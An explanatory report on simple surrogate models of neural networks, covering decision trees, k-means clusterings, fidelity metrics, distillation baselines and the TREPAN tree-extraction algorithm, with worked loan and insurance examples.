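# Simple surrogate models of deep neural networks: how faithfully decision trees and clusterings can mimic them

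## What a surrogate model is and why people build one

A surrogate model is a simple model that people fit to the outputs of a complex one so that they can read the simple model instead. In this report, the complex model is a deep neural network, which computes its output from so many adjustable numbers, often millions or billions, that nobody can tell from the numbers alone why a given input leads to a given output. The surrogates are decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of tests, and clusterings, which group similar inputs. The network that a surrogate copies is the target network (papers also call it the teacher or the black box), and fidelity is how closely the surrogate copies it.

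A bank might use a neural network to score loan applicants. The network receives details such as an applicant's income, existing debt and years in the current job, and outputs a probability of repayment. The bank lends if the probability is high enough. To see what drives these decisions, the bank's analysts run a few thousand applications through the network and record its decision on each. Then they fit a small decision tree to predict the network's decisions, rather than whether the applicants actually repaid. Since the network produces an output for any input, the analysts can also invent as many applicants as they like and label them the same way.

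Lenders and insurers have legal reasons to want such a tree. *When stakes are high* (Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté, 2020) cites the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give detailed reasons for credit decisions, and the European Union's data protection law. A readable copy can also help developers find bias, or places where the network relies on quirks of its training data.

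Engineers use "surrogate model" differently, to mean a fast emulator of a slow simulation, and the emulator is often as opaque as any other black box (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*).

### Inside the target network

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. The input layer holds the features of one case, such as income and debt. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs come close to the right answers on the training data.

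Without activation functions, depth would be pointless. A weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, so the deepest network would amount to a linear model. The textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* gives the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the most popular activation function:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

The unit is on when the sum z is positive and passes through unchanged, and off when z is negative and becomes zero.

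Suppose a network has a single input x and two hidden ReLU units, one computing max(x, 0) and the other max(−x, 0), and outputs their sum. When x is positive, only the first unit is on and the output is x; when x is negative, only the second is on and the output is −x. The network therefore computes the absolute value of x, whose graph is a V made of two straight pieces. Large ReLU networks have the same structure in many dimensions. The output changes linearly with the input as long as no unit switches on or off, and the slope can change when one does. An input's activation pattern records which units are on and which are off. A network with n hidden units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, and even a modest network can have a very large number of linear pieces.

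### How trees and clusterings make predictions

A decision tree begins at a root, where a test on a feature sends each input down one of the branches. Further tests follow until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Each path from root to leaf reads as an if-then rule.

*Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (Wilhelm and Zweig, 2024) works through a loan case small enough to check by hand. Six elves and four ogres, groups invented to keep real-world disputes out of the example, apply to a bank for loans. The bank's black box approves only elves who earn more than 10 coins a month. Three of the elves and two of the ogres earn more than that, so the black box approves the three elves and refuses the other seven applicants.

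CART, a standard algorithm, grows the surrogate tree by choosing the test that leaves the resulting groups least impure. It measures impurity with the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each label. The index is 0 when everyone in a group has the same label, and 0.5 when a group is split evenly between two labels. For all ten applicants it is 1 − 0.3² − 0.7² = 0.42. A test on salary produces five low earners, all refused (index 0), and five high earners, three of them approved (index 0.48), for a weighted average of 0.24. A test on species produces four ogres, all refused (index 0), and six elves, half of them approved (index 0.5), for a weighted average of 0.30. The salary test has the lower average, so CART puts it at the root. A species test on the high earners then separates approvals from refusals completely, and the finished tree has three leaves and matches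 all ten decisions.

A tree with species at the root would classify every applicant in the same way. Which of the two trees CART produces depends on the mix of applicants in the sample, so the top test is not necessarily the factor that counts most in the black box. CART is also greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at each step without looking ahead, because finding the best tree overall is computationally intractable in general.

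A clustering needs one more step before it can make predictions. The k-means algorithm divides inputs into k groups, starting from k points called centroids. It assigns every input to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its assigned inputs, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Suppose four applicants have incomes of 8, 10, 30 and 32, and the centroids start at 8 and 10. In the first round, only the applicant with an income of 8 joins the first group, and the other three move the second centroid to 24. In the next round, the applicant with an income of 10 switches to the first group, the centroids move to 9 and 31, and nothing changes after that. No round increases the total squared distance between inputs and their centroids, but the final grouping may not be the best one, so people usually run the algorithm from several sets of starting centroids.

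To make predictions with the clusters, the analysts give each one an output, such as the target network's majority decision on its members, or the average if the output is a number. If the network refuses the two poorer applicants and approves the two richer ones, the clusters become "refuse" and "approve". A new applicant gets the output of the nearest centroid, which here means approval above an income of 20. If the network's cut-off is 25, the surrogate wrongly approves applicants with incomes between 20 and 25. Ordinary k-means places its clusters without using the network's outputs, whereas CART uses them to choose every split.

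The same procedure works on a network's hidden activations. For each input, a layer's activations are a list of numbers, and k-means can group inputs by those lists instead of by the original features.

### Fidelity and accuracy

The surrogate tree for the elves and ogres has perfect fidelity on that sample because it agrees with the black box on every applicant. If the two high-earning ogres would have repaid, and the black box was right about the other eight applicants, then both the black box and the tree are 80% accurate. Fidelity measures how often the surrogate agrees with the target network, while accuracy measures how often a model is correct. A faithful copy of a biased model has the same bias, which makes it useful for finding that bias.

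A surrogate can match a network closely and still predict the true outcomes much less accurately than the network does. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small ReLU network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67. A plain linear model fitted directly to the true costs scored 0.78. It is unsurprising that the surrogate did somewhat worse than this model, since direct fitting minimizes error on the true costs in the training data, while the surrogate was fitted to the network's predictions. But the gap is large enough to be a reason not to take 0.92 as a sign that the surrogate has captured what makes the network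 good.

A surrogate that matches its target model on ten applicants may still differ from it on an eleventh. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) distinguishes empirical surrogates, which are fitted to agree with the target on a finite set of inputs, from faithful surrogates, which give the target's output on every input in the domain. Most surrogates are empirical.

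### Global and local surrogates

The bank's tree is a global surrogate, because the analysts mean it to mimic the network for all applicants. A local surrogate is meant to mimic the network only near one input. For one refused applicant, the analysts could generate slight variants of the application, such as one with a little more income or less debt, run the network on them, and fit a simple model to the outputs, giving the closest variants the most weight. LIME, a widely used method, works this way, usually with a linear model.

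Mimicking a network locally is easier, because a complicated function can look simple over a small region. But a local surrogate explains only one decision and may be useless for the next applicant. It also depends on how the neighbourhood is chosen, and there is no settled rule for choosing it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns in *Annexe 3* that small changes in the neighbourhood's scale can produce very different explanations. A global surrogate avoids that choice, but *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes that it can smooth away real differences between regions of the input. Some surrogates fall between the two, such as a tree meant only for salaried applicants under 40. A surrogate's coverage is the share of inputs for which it is meant to hold.

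### Explaining a network or replacing it

People use surrogates either to explain a network's decisions or to make decisions in its place, and evidence that supports one use may not support the other. A surrogate that only explains the network needs high fidelity, meaning that its outputs match the network's, on the inputs in question, including those the network gets wrong. If it gives the right answer where the network errs, it is a worse explanation of the network. A surrogate that will make the decisions itself needs to be accurate on real outcomes, and its disagreements with the network are harmless where the surrogate is right.

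Henckaerts and colleagues built their model for the second use. They first predicted claims in six motor insurance portfolios with a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. They then computed how the model's average prediction changes with each feature, and grouped feature values with similar effects using the same squared-distance criterion as k-means. Finally, they fitted a regression model to the grouped features. An insurer can lay out this regression model as a table and file it with a regulator. They fitted and tuned it on actual claims rather than the boosted-tree model's predictions, which makes sense for a model that will set prices. It performed nearly as well as the boosted-tree model and better than both a linear surrogate and a tree.

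Another advantage of replacing the model is that once an insurer prices from the table, the table contains the real reasons for every quote. A surrogate used only to explain the model does not guarantee this. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about explanations, includes a three-level tree that agrees with a boosted-tree model on 92.1% of held-out cases. That is a good score for so small a tree, but in about 8% of cases it would explain a decision the model did not make. Vidal and Ferry relay the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's broader objection that an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and possible error, and that people should use interpretable models from the start where they can.

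### Distillation

Fitting a surrogate is a special case of distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 trained a small model on the predictions of a large collection of models. Their aim was compression, and most distillation since has also aimed for a smaller or faster student rather than one that people can read.

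A student can train on the teacher's final decisions (hard labels) or on its probabilities (soft targets). Soft targets carry more information. Two applicants approved with probabilities of 51% and 99% have the same hard label but different soft targets. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), also softened the probabilities by dividing the network's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them. With raw scores of 4 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", the probability of approval is about 98% at T = 1 and about 73% at T = 4.

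In their speech recognition experiment, a model trained on all the data classified 58.9% of test frames (short slices of sound) correctly. A model trained on 3% of the data reached 44.5% with hard labels and 57.0% with soft targets from the fully trained model. The student was as unreadable as its teacher, so the result shows how much information the teacher's outputs carry, not whether the method improves interpretability. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) applies the idea to readable students and finds that the benefit disappears when the teacher gives almost all the probability to one class for every input, because its soft targets then look like hard labels.

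### Simple enough to read, complex enough to agree

A surrogate for human readers has to satisfy two demands that pull against each other. Vidal and Ferry write the problem as choosing, from a class of readable models, the surrogate g that minimises

L(g, h) + λ R(g)

where h is the target network, L measures how far g's outputs are from h's, and R measures g's complexity, for instance by the number of leaves in a tree. The number λ sets how much disagreement is worth accepting in exchange for a simpler model. No theorem supplies its value. Somebody has to decide how long a tree the intended readers will put up with, and ICO describes the trade-off as "seemingly unavoidable".

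An ordinary decision tree needs many leaves to follow a ReLU network closely, because each leaf gives one fixed output and the tree can only approximate the network's slopes with steps. Staying within 0.05 of the line y = x between 0 and 1 takes ten leaves, and halving the permitted error doubles the number. A clustering with one fixed output per cluster has the same limitation. Deeper trees also quickly become harder to read, because, as Wilhelm and Zweig note, a complete binary tree of height h contains 2ʰ rules. The three-level tree in *ReasonX* can have at most eight rules. A deeper tree would agree with its target more often, but at ten levels it could have 1,024 rules, more than most loan officers would read.

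## How agreement with the network is measured

To compute a fidelity score, analysts run the target network h and the surrogate g on the same test inputs, compare each pair of outputs and average the results. The formula depends on whether the outputs are labels, probabilities or other numbers. The choice of test inputs, called the query distribution, matters at least as much as the formula. The test inputs should not include those used to fit the surrogate, because a large enough tree can memorise the network's outputs on them. A score also means little without the surrogate's coverage (the share of inputs it is meant for), because restricting a surrogate to the easiest inputs can produce a high score.

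### Agreement on labels

For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the simplest measure is label agreement, the share of the n test inputs on which both models output the same label:

agreement = (number of inputs with g(x) = h(x)) / n

Papers on distillation call this top-1 agreement. Papers on retraining call the opposite quantity, the share of inputs with different labels, churn.

Label agreement is easy to understand, but it can be misleadingly high when the network gives most inputs the same label. Suppose a network that screens payments for fraud outputs "no" for 95% of them. A surrogate that outputs "no" for every payment agrees with the network 95% of the time, although it contains no information about which payments the network flags.

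Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models would reach by chance if they used each label as often as these two do:

κ = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

The chance term is the sum, over all labels, of the share of inputs to which the network gives the label multiplied by the share to which the surrogate gives it. For the constant surrogate this is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so κ = (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0. A perfect copy has κ = 1.

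The F1 score, computed against the network's labels instead of the true ones, deals with the same problem by concentrating on one class, usually the rare one. If TP is the number of inputs that both models label "yes", FP the number that only the surrogate labels "yes", and FN the number that only the network labels "yes", then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The constant surrogate has no true positives, so its F1 is 0. The table compares it with two other surrogates on 100 payments, five of which the network flags.

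| Surrogate | Agreement | Kappa | F1 on "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Flags 3 of the network's 5, plus 2 others | 96% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Flags all 5, plus 6 others | 94% | 0.60 | 0.63 |

By agreement alone, the surrogate that finds every flagged payment comes last, behind the one that finds none.

Both corrections have weaknesses. F1 ignores the inputs that both models label "no", and it depends on which class the analysts choose as "yes". Swapping the labels raises the constant surrogate's F1 from 0 to 0.97. Kappa depends on how common each label is. A surrogate that matches the network on 90% of its yeses and 90% of its noes has a kappa of 0.80 if the two labels are equally common, but only 0.43 if 5% of the network's labels are yeses. This makes kappas from different tasks hard to compare. It is safest to report agreement together with the share of the network's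 most common label, which is the agreement a surrogate would get by always giving that label.

Test sets are also often small enough for luck to matter. Suppose a surrogate agrees with its network on 94.1% of 303 cases, as one decision tree fitted to a heart-disease network did. If the cases are a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.941 × 0.059 / 303) ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7 percentage points either way. The true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 91.4% to 96.8%, and a rival surrogate that scored 93% would not be clearly worse. Cutting the margin to half a point would take about 8,500 cases. That would be expensive for a test of accuracy, because somebody has to find out the true answer for each case. For a test of fidelity the network supplies the labels, so the analysts can generate as many cases as they like. The price is that the score then describes the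 generated cases, which may not resemble real patients.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

High agreement does guarantee one thing about accuracy, whatever the task. The accuracies of the network and the surrogate on the same inputs can differ by at most 1 minus their agreement:

|accuracy(h) − accuracy(g)| ≤ 1 − agreement

To prove this, let A be the share of inputs that only the network labels correctly, and B the share that only the surrogate labels correctly. On all other inputs, both models are right or both are wrong, so the network's accuracy minus the surrogate's is A − B. The two models output different labels on every input counted in A or B, so A + B is at most 1 − agreement. Since neither A nor B can be negative, the size of A − B is at most A + B, and the two accuracies therefore differ by at most 1 − agreement.

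At 94.1% agreement, the surrogate's accuracy is within 5.9 percentage points of the network's. The gap is that large only if the same model is right every time the two disagree. Either model could be the more accurate one.

The error rates of two models also set a lower limit on how often they agree. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves that their disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Accuracy alone can therefore make one model look like a faithful copy of another. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, because their accuracies differ by 40 points. The 75%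 model must agree with it on at least 70%, because their error rates add up to 30%. The 75% model looks like the better copy, even though all three models were trained separately.

Similar accuracy is very weak evidence that a surrogate agrees with the network. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of small ReLU networks on random resamples of the same data, for nine tasks such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic. On average, the two networks in a pair differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the task, but gave different labels to 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases. A surrogate as accurate as the network may likewise disagree with it on a fifth of its decisions.

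### Divergence between predicted probabilities

Label agreement also ignores how confident the models are. If the network gives a loan applicant a 51% chance of repaying and the surrogate gives 49%, the labels differ although the outputs are almost the same. The labels would match if the two models gave 90% and 60%, even though those outputs are far apart. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) points out that two models can have similar accuracy and rarely disagree on labels, yet have very different scores.

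The usual measure for probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. If the network gives class k the probability p(k) and the surrogate gives it q(k), then for one input

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(k) ln( p(k) / q(k) )

where the sum runs over the classes. KL is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The fidelity score is the average over all test inputs, and lower is better. For the applicant with 90% and 60%, KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. For the applicant with 51% and 49% it is about 0.0008. KL therefore ranks the two cases in the opposite order from label agreement, and for a bank that sets interest rates by the probability of repayment, KL's order is the useful one.

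KL is not symmetric, and swapping the network's and the surrogate's probabilities changes the 0.23 to 0.31. It is also infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to a class to which the network gives a positive probability. This is a practical problem for decision trees. If the network approved every applicant who reached a leaf, and the tree outputs the share of approvals in the leaf, its probability of refusal there is exactly zero, and that one leaf can make the average infinite.

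The Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JS, avoids both problems by comparing each model with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. If the network gives an applicant a probability of 90% and the surrogate gives 60%, JS is about 0.06. If the surrogate gives 100% instead, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is infinite, but JS is only about 0.04.

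Neither divergence shows how many decisions would change, and in KL a few confident mismatches can outweigh many small ones. One applicant to whom the network gives 99% and the surrogate 1% adds about as much to the total as twenty applicants to whom the network gives 90% and the surrogate 60%. It therefore makes sense to report label agreement along with either divergence.

### R-squared for numerical outputs

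Some networks predict a quantity, such as the cost of an insurance claim. Exact matches are then too much to ask, and the common measure is R², computed with the network's outputs in the place of the true values:

R²(g, h) = 1 − (mean of (h(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of h(x))

A surrogate that always outputs the network's average has an R² of 0, so a constant surrogate cannot score well. A worse surrogate has a negative R².

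Because R² divides by the variance of the network's outputs, it depends on how varied the test inputs are. Suppose the surrogate is typically off by 5 units. If the network's outputs have a standard deviation of 20, R² is 1 − 25/400 = 0.94. On a more uniform group of inputs, where the standard deviation is 10, the same errors give 0.75. Squaring also gives large errors most of the weight, so a surrogate can have a high R² because it matches a few very expensive claims, even if it is poor on ordinary ones. Reporting the typical error in the original units as well is easy and helps readers avoid mistaking a difference in output variance for a difference in accuracy.

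Eshbaugh measures how nearly linear a network is with a linearity score, the R² between the network's outputs and the linear function that fits them best. A score near 1 means that a weighted sum of the features closely reproduces the network's outputs. The score describes the network, not the data, since a network can compute a nearly linear function on data with a strongly curved pattern.

The simplest of Eshbaugh's three experiments checks that the linearity score behaves sensibly. The data follow y = x sin(x) plus a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units fits them with an R² of 0.98. The linearity score is −0.01, and a linear model fitted directly to the data does no better. These results were inevitable because x sin(x) takes the same value at x and −x, so the best straight line through it is flat.

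The medical insurance experiment is more surprising. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 with the network but only 0.67 with the true costs, lower than both the network's 0.87 and the 0.78 of a linear model fitted to those costs. Eshbaugh concludes that the network outperforms a linear model because of the part of its function that the surrogate misses. That explains why the surrogate does worse than the network, but not why it does so much worse than another linear model.

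A short derivation shows how unusual that second gap is. Let y be the true cost, b the best linear fit to y, and g the best linear fit to the network h, and suppose that both are exact least-squares fits on the same distribution that supplies the scores. Least squares leaves errors y − b that have no linear pattern in the features, so the surrogate's squared error splits into two parts:

mean (y − g)² = mean (y − b)² + mean (b − g)²

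Least-squares fits also subtract. The best linear fit to y minus the best linear fit to h is the best linear fit to y − h, the network's errors. So b − g is the linear part of the network's errors, and its mean square cannot exceed that of the errors as a whole:

mean (b − g)² ≤ mean (y − h)²

Putting the two together and dividing by the variance of y gives

R²(g, y) ≥ R²(b, y) − (1 − R²(h, y)) = 0.78 − 0.13 = 0.65

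The surrogate's 0.67 is almost at this floor. For the surrogate to score 0.67, the linear part of the network's errors would have to account for 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11 of the variance in costs, out of 0.13 for all its errors. About 85% of the network's squared error would then come from a weighted sum of the features, and adding that sum to the network's output would raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98.

Training is unlikely to have missed such an easy improvement, so the assumptions of the derivation probably do not hold. The test cases may differ from the cases used for fitting, or the surrogate may not be an exact least-squares fit. Either way, the gap between 0.67 and 0.78 is not a normal result of fitting a surrogate. If a network's errors have no linear part, then b − g is zero, and the linear surrogate is the same model as the linear fit to the data. The experiment is close to the worst case,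 so it overstates how badly a high-fidelity surrogate usually predicts the true outcomes.

### Fidelity when the inputs shift

Eshbaugh's remaining experiment uses California house prices to test whether fidelity is still informative when the inputs change. Eshbaugh trained only on the middle 80% of the income range, then tested the network and its linear surrogate on that range and on the poorest and richest tenths. The errors below are root-mean-square errors against the true prices, in units of $100,000.

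| Test inputs | R² between surrogate and network | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the richest tenth, the network's error is almost 80% larger than in the middle range, and the surrogate becomes more accurate than the network. Fidelity hardly changes, so analysts who watched only the fidelity score would not have noticed that the network had become less accurate. For numerical predictions, the counterpart of the accuracy bound is that the root-mean-square errors of the two models can differ by at most the root-mean-square difference between their outputs. The reversal is consistent with this bound, which limits the gap between the errors but allows either model to be more accurate.

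In the poorest tenth, by contrast, fidelity collapses, although the network is nearly as accurate as before and the surrogate is slightly more accurate. Eshbaugh attributes the collapse to the network behaving in a strongly non-linear way at low incomes. The R² formula could also explain part of it. If the network's predictions vary less among poor districts than in the middle range, the same disagreement in dollars gives a lower R². The root-mean-square difference between the two models' outputs would separate the two explanations.

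Simplified versions of transformers, the type of network behind language models, have also lost fidelity on unfamiliar inputs. For them, as for linear surrogates, a single score on familiar inputs is a poor guide to fidelity on other inputs.

### What counts as a good score

A fidelity score such as 90% agreement can be judged only against the agreement that other models reach with the same network, because no general threshold separates good scores from bad ones. A surrogate that always gives the same output provides a low baseline, while another copy of the network, trained in the same way from a different random seed, provides a much more demanding one.

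A random seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained networks ten times on each of several image collections and compared the labels the networks gave to test images. The collections include CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has a thousand categories.

| Image collection | Accuracy | Agreement between two runs |
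|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 73.2% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 61.0% | 73.0% |

A surrogate that agreed with a CIFAR-100 network on 80% of test images would match that network more closely than a retrained copy does, but 80% agreement would be poor on CIFAR-10.

In three of the five rows, agreement is close to accuracy. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) explains why this often happens. It proves that two training runs disagree, on average, exactly as often as a single run errs if the runs taken together are well calibrated. This means that when 70% of runs choose a label, that label is right 70% of the time. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) applies the rule to medical predictions and says that networks trained by standard methods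 naturally meet this condition. But in the ImageNet and iNaturalist rows, runs agree about 9 and 12 points more often than the rule predicts. A network's accuracy is therefore a reasonable first guess at the seed yardstick, but it is better to retrain the network and measure agreement directly.

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) compared networks trained on tables of personal data, which are closer to the bank's problem. It used 24 networks that differed only in their seeds. On the Adult dataset, at least two of the 24 disagreed on 8.7% of test cases, so a retrained copy agrees with the original on at least 91.3%. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, all 24 networks agreed on only 43% of applicants. For the other 57%, whether an applicant was classified as a good or bad credit risk could depend on the seed. A surrogate can still copy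 one particular network on this dataset, but much of what it copies will be due to that network's seed.

The seed yardstick depends on what changes between runs. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that runs with the same starting weights disagreed less, while fixing only the order of the examples made little difference. Even with every random choice fixed, runs on graphics processors still disagreed on 3.7% of images, because the hardware does not add numbers in the same order each time. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on tables and images and also found that different starting weights often caused more disagreement than the order of the examples. A seed yardstick that keeps the starting weights fixed therefore tends to look too strict.

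### How well an identical network can copy

Distillation experiments provide another yardstick. Stanton and colleagues trained student networks only on their teachers' outputs. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher, so it could in principle have learned the same weights and become a perfect copy. When the teacher was a small network trained on 200 images of handwritten digits, a student given enough images agreed with it on over 99% of test images. Agreement was much lower on harder tasks, at 77.2% on CIFAR-100, 85.5% on ImageNet and 86.5% on film reviews.

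The cause was mostly the difficulty of training. On CIFAR-100, the student's agreement with the teacher on the images used to train it was 79.0% after 300 passes through the data and still only 83.3% after 5,000. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights, agreement reached nearly 100% if the teacher's share was at least 37.5%, but not if it was 25%. A surrogate that reaches 75% agreement on such a task is therefore close to what an identical network achieves in practice, and its simplicity cannot be the only obstacle.

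In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students only a fraction of the teacher's training data. As in earlier work, the students never reached 100% agreement with the teacher, but the more a student's agreement exceeded that of a network trained on the true labels, the more accuracy it gained from distillation. By contrast, Stanton and colleagues had found that closer copies were sometimes less accurate, which suggested that copying the teacher was not what made distillation useful.

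A surrogate's agreement with a network needs to be compared with that of a control model trained without the network's outputs, because two accurate models agree on easy inputs even if neither copies the other. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) compared students, which were trained to imitate a teacher network's outputs, with controls that had the same starting weights as the teacher but never saw its outputs. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the students disagreed with the teacher on 15.1% of test images and the controls on 15.3%, so almost none of the students' agreement came from distillation. The difference was larger on a collection of spoken commands, where the students disagreed with the teacher on 11.4% and the controls on 14.4%.

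The teacher classified 99.98% of its own training images correctly, which probably explains the TinyImageNet result. Its outputs on those images were almost the same as the true labels, so the students had little else to copy. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the teacher on randomly distorted images, which it could not fit so perfectly, the students disagreed with it on 13.6% of test images and the controls on 19.6%. Similarly, if a network fits its training data almost perfectly, a tree fitted to its outputs on those data will be close to an ordinary tree fitted to the true labels. Fitting the tree to the network's outputs on new inputs avoids this problem.

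Mason-Williams and colleagues also measured agreement separately on the inputs the teacher got right and the ones it got wrong. With the distorted images, distillation raised agreement on the teacher's mistakes by about 12 percentage points over the best control, far more than on its correct answers. They regard this as a danger because the student copies the teacher's errors, but a surrogate meant to explain a network should copy them. A model that always gave the true answer would agree with a 90% accurate network on 90% of inputs and reproduce none of its mistakes, so agreement on the mistakes is much better evidence of copying than overall agreement.

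The matching control for a surrogate decision tree is a tree of the same size fitted to the true labels. If the control agrees with the network on 90% of inputs and the surrogate agrees on 91%, access to the network's outputs has raised agreement by only one percentage point.

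## How a decision tree is extracted from a network

The simplest way to extract a tree from a network is to run CART on inputs labelled with the network's outputs. But each split leaves less data for choosing the next one. If 1,000 loan applications reach the root and each test splits them in half, only about 31 reach each node after five tests, and CART has to choose the sixth test using those. Since the network can also label invented applications, an extraction algorithm can generate more for the nodes that have too few.

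### TREPAN

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a trained network. TREPAN uses the network as an oracle, which means it can ask for the network's label on any input and treats that label as correct, even when the network is wrong.

TREPAN first labels the training examples with the network. Before choosing a test for a node, it makes sure the node has enough examples, at least 1,000 in the original experiments. If only 31 training examples reach the node, it generates the other 969. Each generated example must satisfy the tests on the path from the root. At a node below "income above 30" and "debt below 10", TREPAN draws an income above 30, a debt below 10 and values for all other features at random, following each feature's distribution in the training data. It then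 labels the resulting applicant with the network.

Drawing each feature separately can produce impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the current job. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, reduces this problem by re-estimating the distributions from the training examples that reach a node, if the new distributions differ significantly from those higher in the tree. After a split at age 25, for example, generated applicants under 25 can get job histories based on those of training applicants under 25.

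TREPAN also differs from CART in the order in which it grows the tree. It scores every leaf n by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(n) is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. It then expands the leaf with the highest score. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 95% of them scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A leaf that receives only 10% but agrees on 70% scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first. The score is simply the share of all inputs on which the tree and the network disagree because of that leaf. This order makes good use of a limited number of tests, which matters when people are going to read the tree.

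TREPAN's tests can be more complex than CART's. An m-of-n test lists n conditions and is true if at least m of them hold, for example "at least two of: income above 30, no existing debt, more than five years in the job". A tree of single-feature tests needs five tests to express the same rule. Such rules suit neural networks because a hidden unit that adds up several inputs with similar weights and switches on above a threshold does something close to counting. TREPAN builds an m-of-n test by starting from the best single-feature test and adding conditions, each time either keeping m the same or raising it by one, as long as each addition improves how well the test separates the network's labels.

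A node becomes a leaf when TREPAN is confident that nearly all inputs there have the same label. In the original experiments this meant 95% confidence that at least 95% of them do. By the formula in Craven's thesis, the number of examples needed, all with the same label, is

z²(1 − ε) / ε = 1.645² × 0.95 / 0.05 ≈ 51.4

so 52 are enough. TREPAN also stops when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

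### How closely TREPAN's trees matched their networks

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four classification tasks with two labels each. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with no more than 40 units. For comparison, they trained trees directly on the true labels with C4.5, an algorithm similar to CART.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity | Tests in TREPAN tree |
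|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA sites where gene reading starts) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The numbers of tests are averages over repeated runs. The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task. On protein-coding DNA, they were also far smaller than the C4.5 trees, which averaged 155 tests.

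Craven and Shavlik did not report how often the C4.5 trees agreed with the networks, which would be the natural control for these fidelity scores. For heart disease, the accuracies still show that TREPAN's tree matched the network more closely than C4.5's did. The network and the C4.5 tree differ in accuracy by 13.5 points, so they can agree on at most 86.5% of cases, compared with 94.1% for TREPAN. On the other three tasks, the accuracies are too close to show this.

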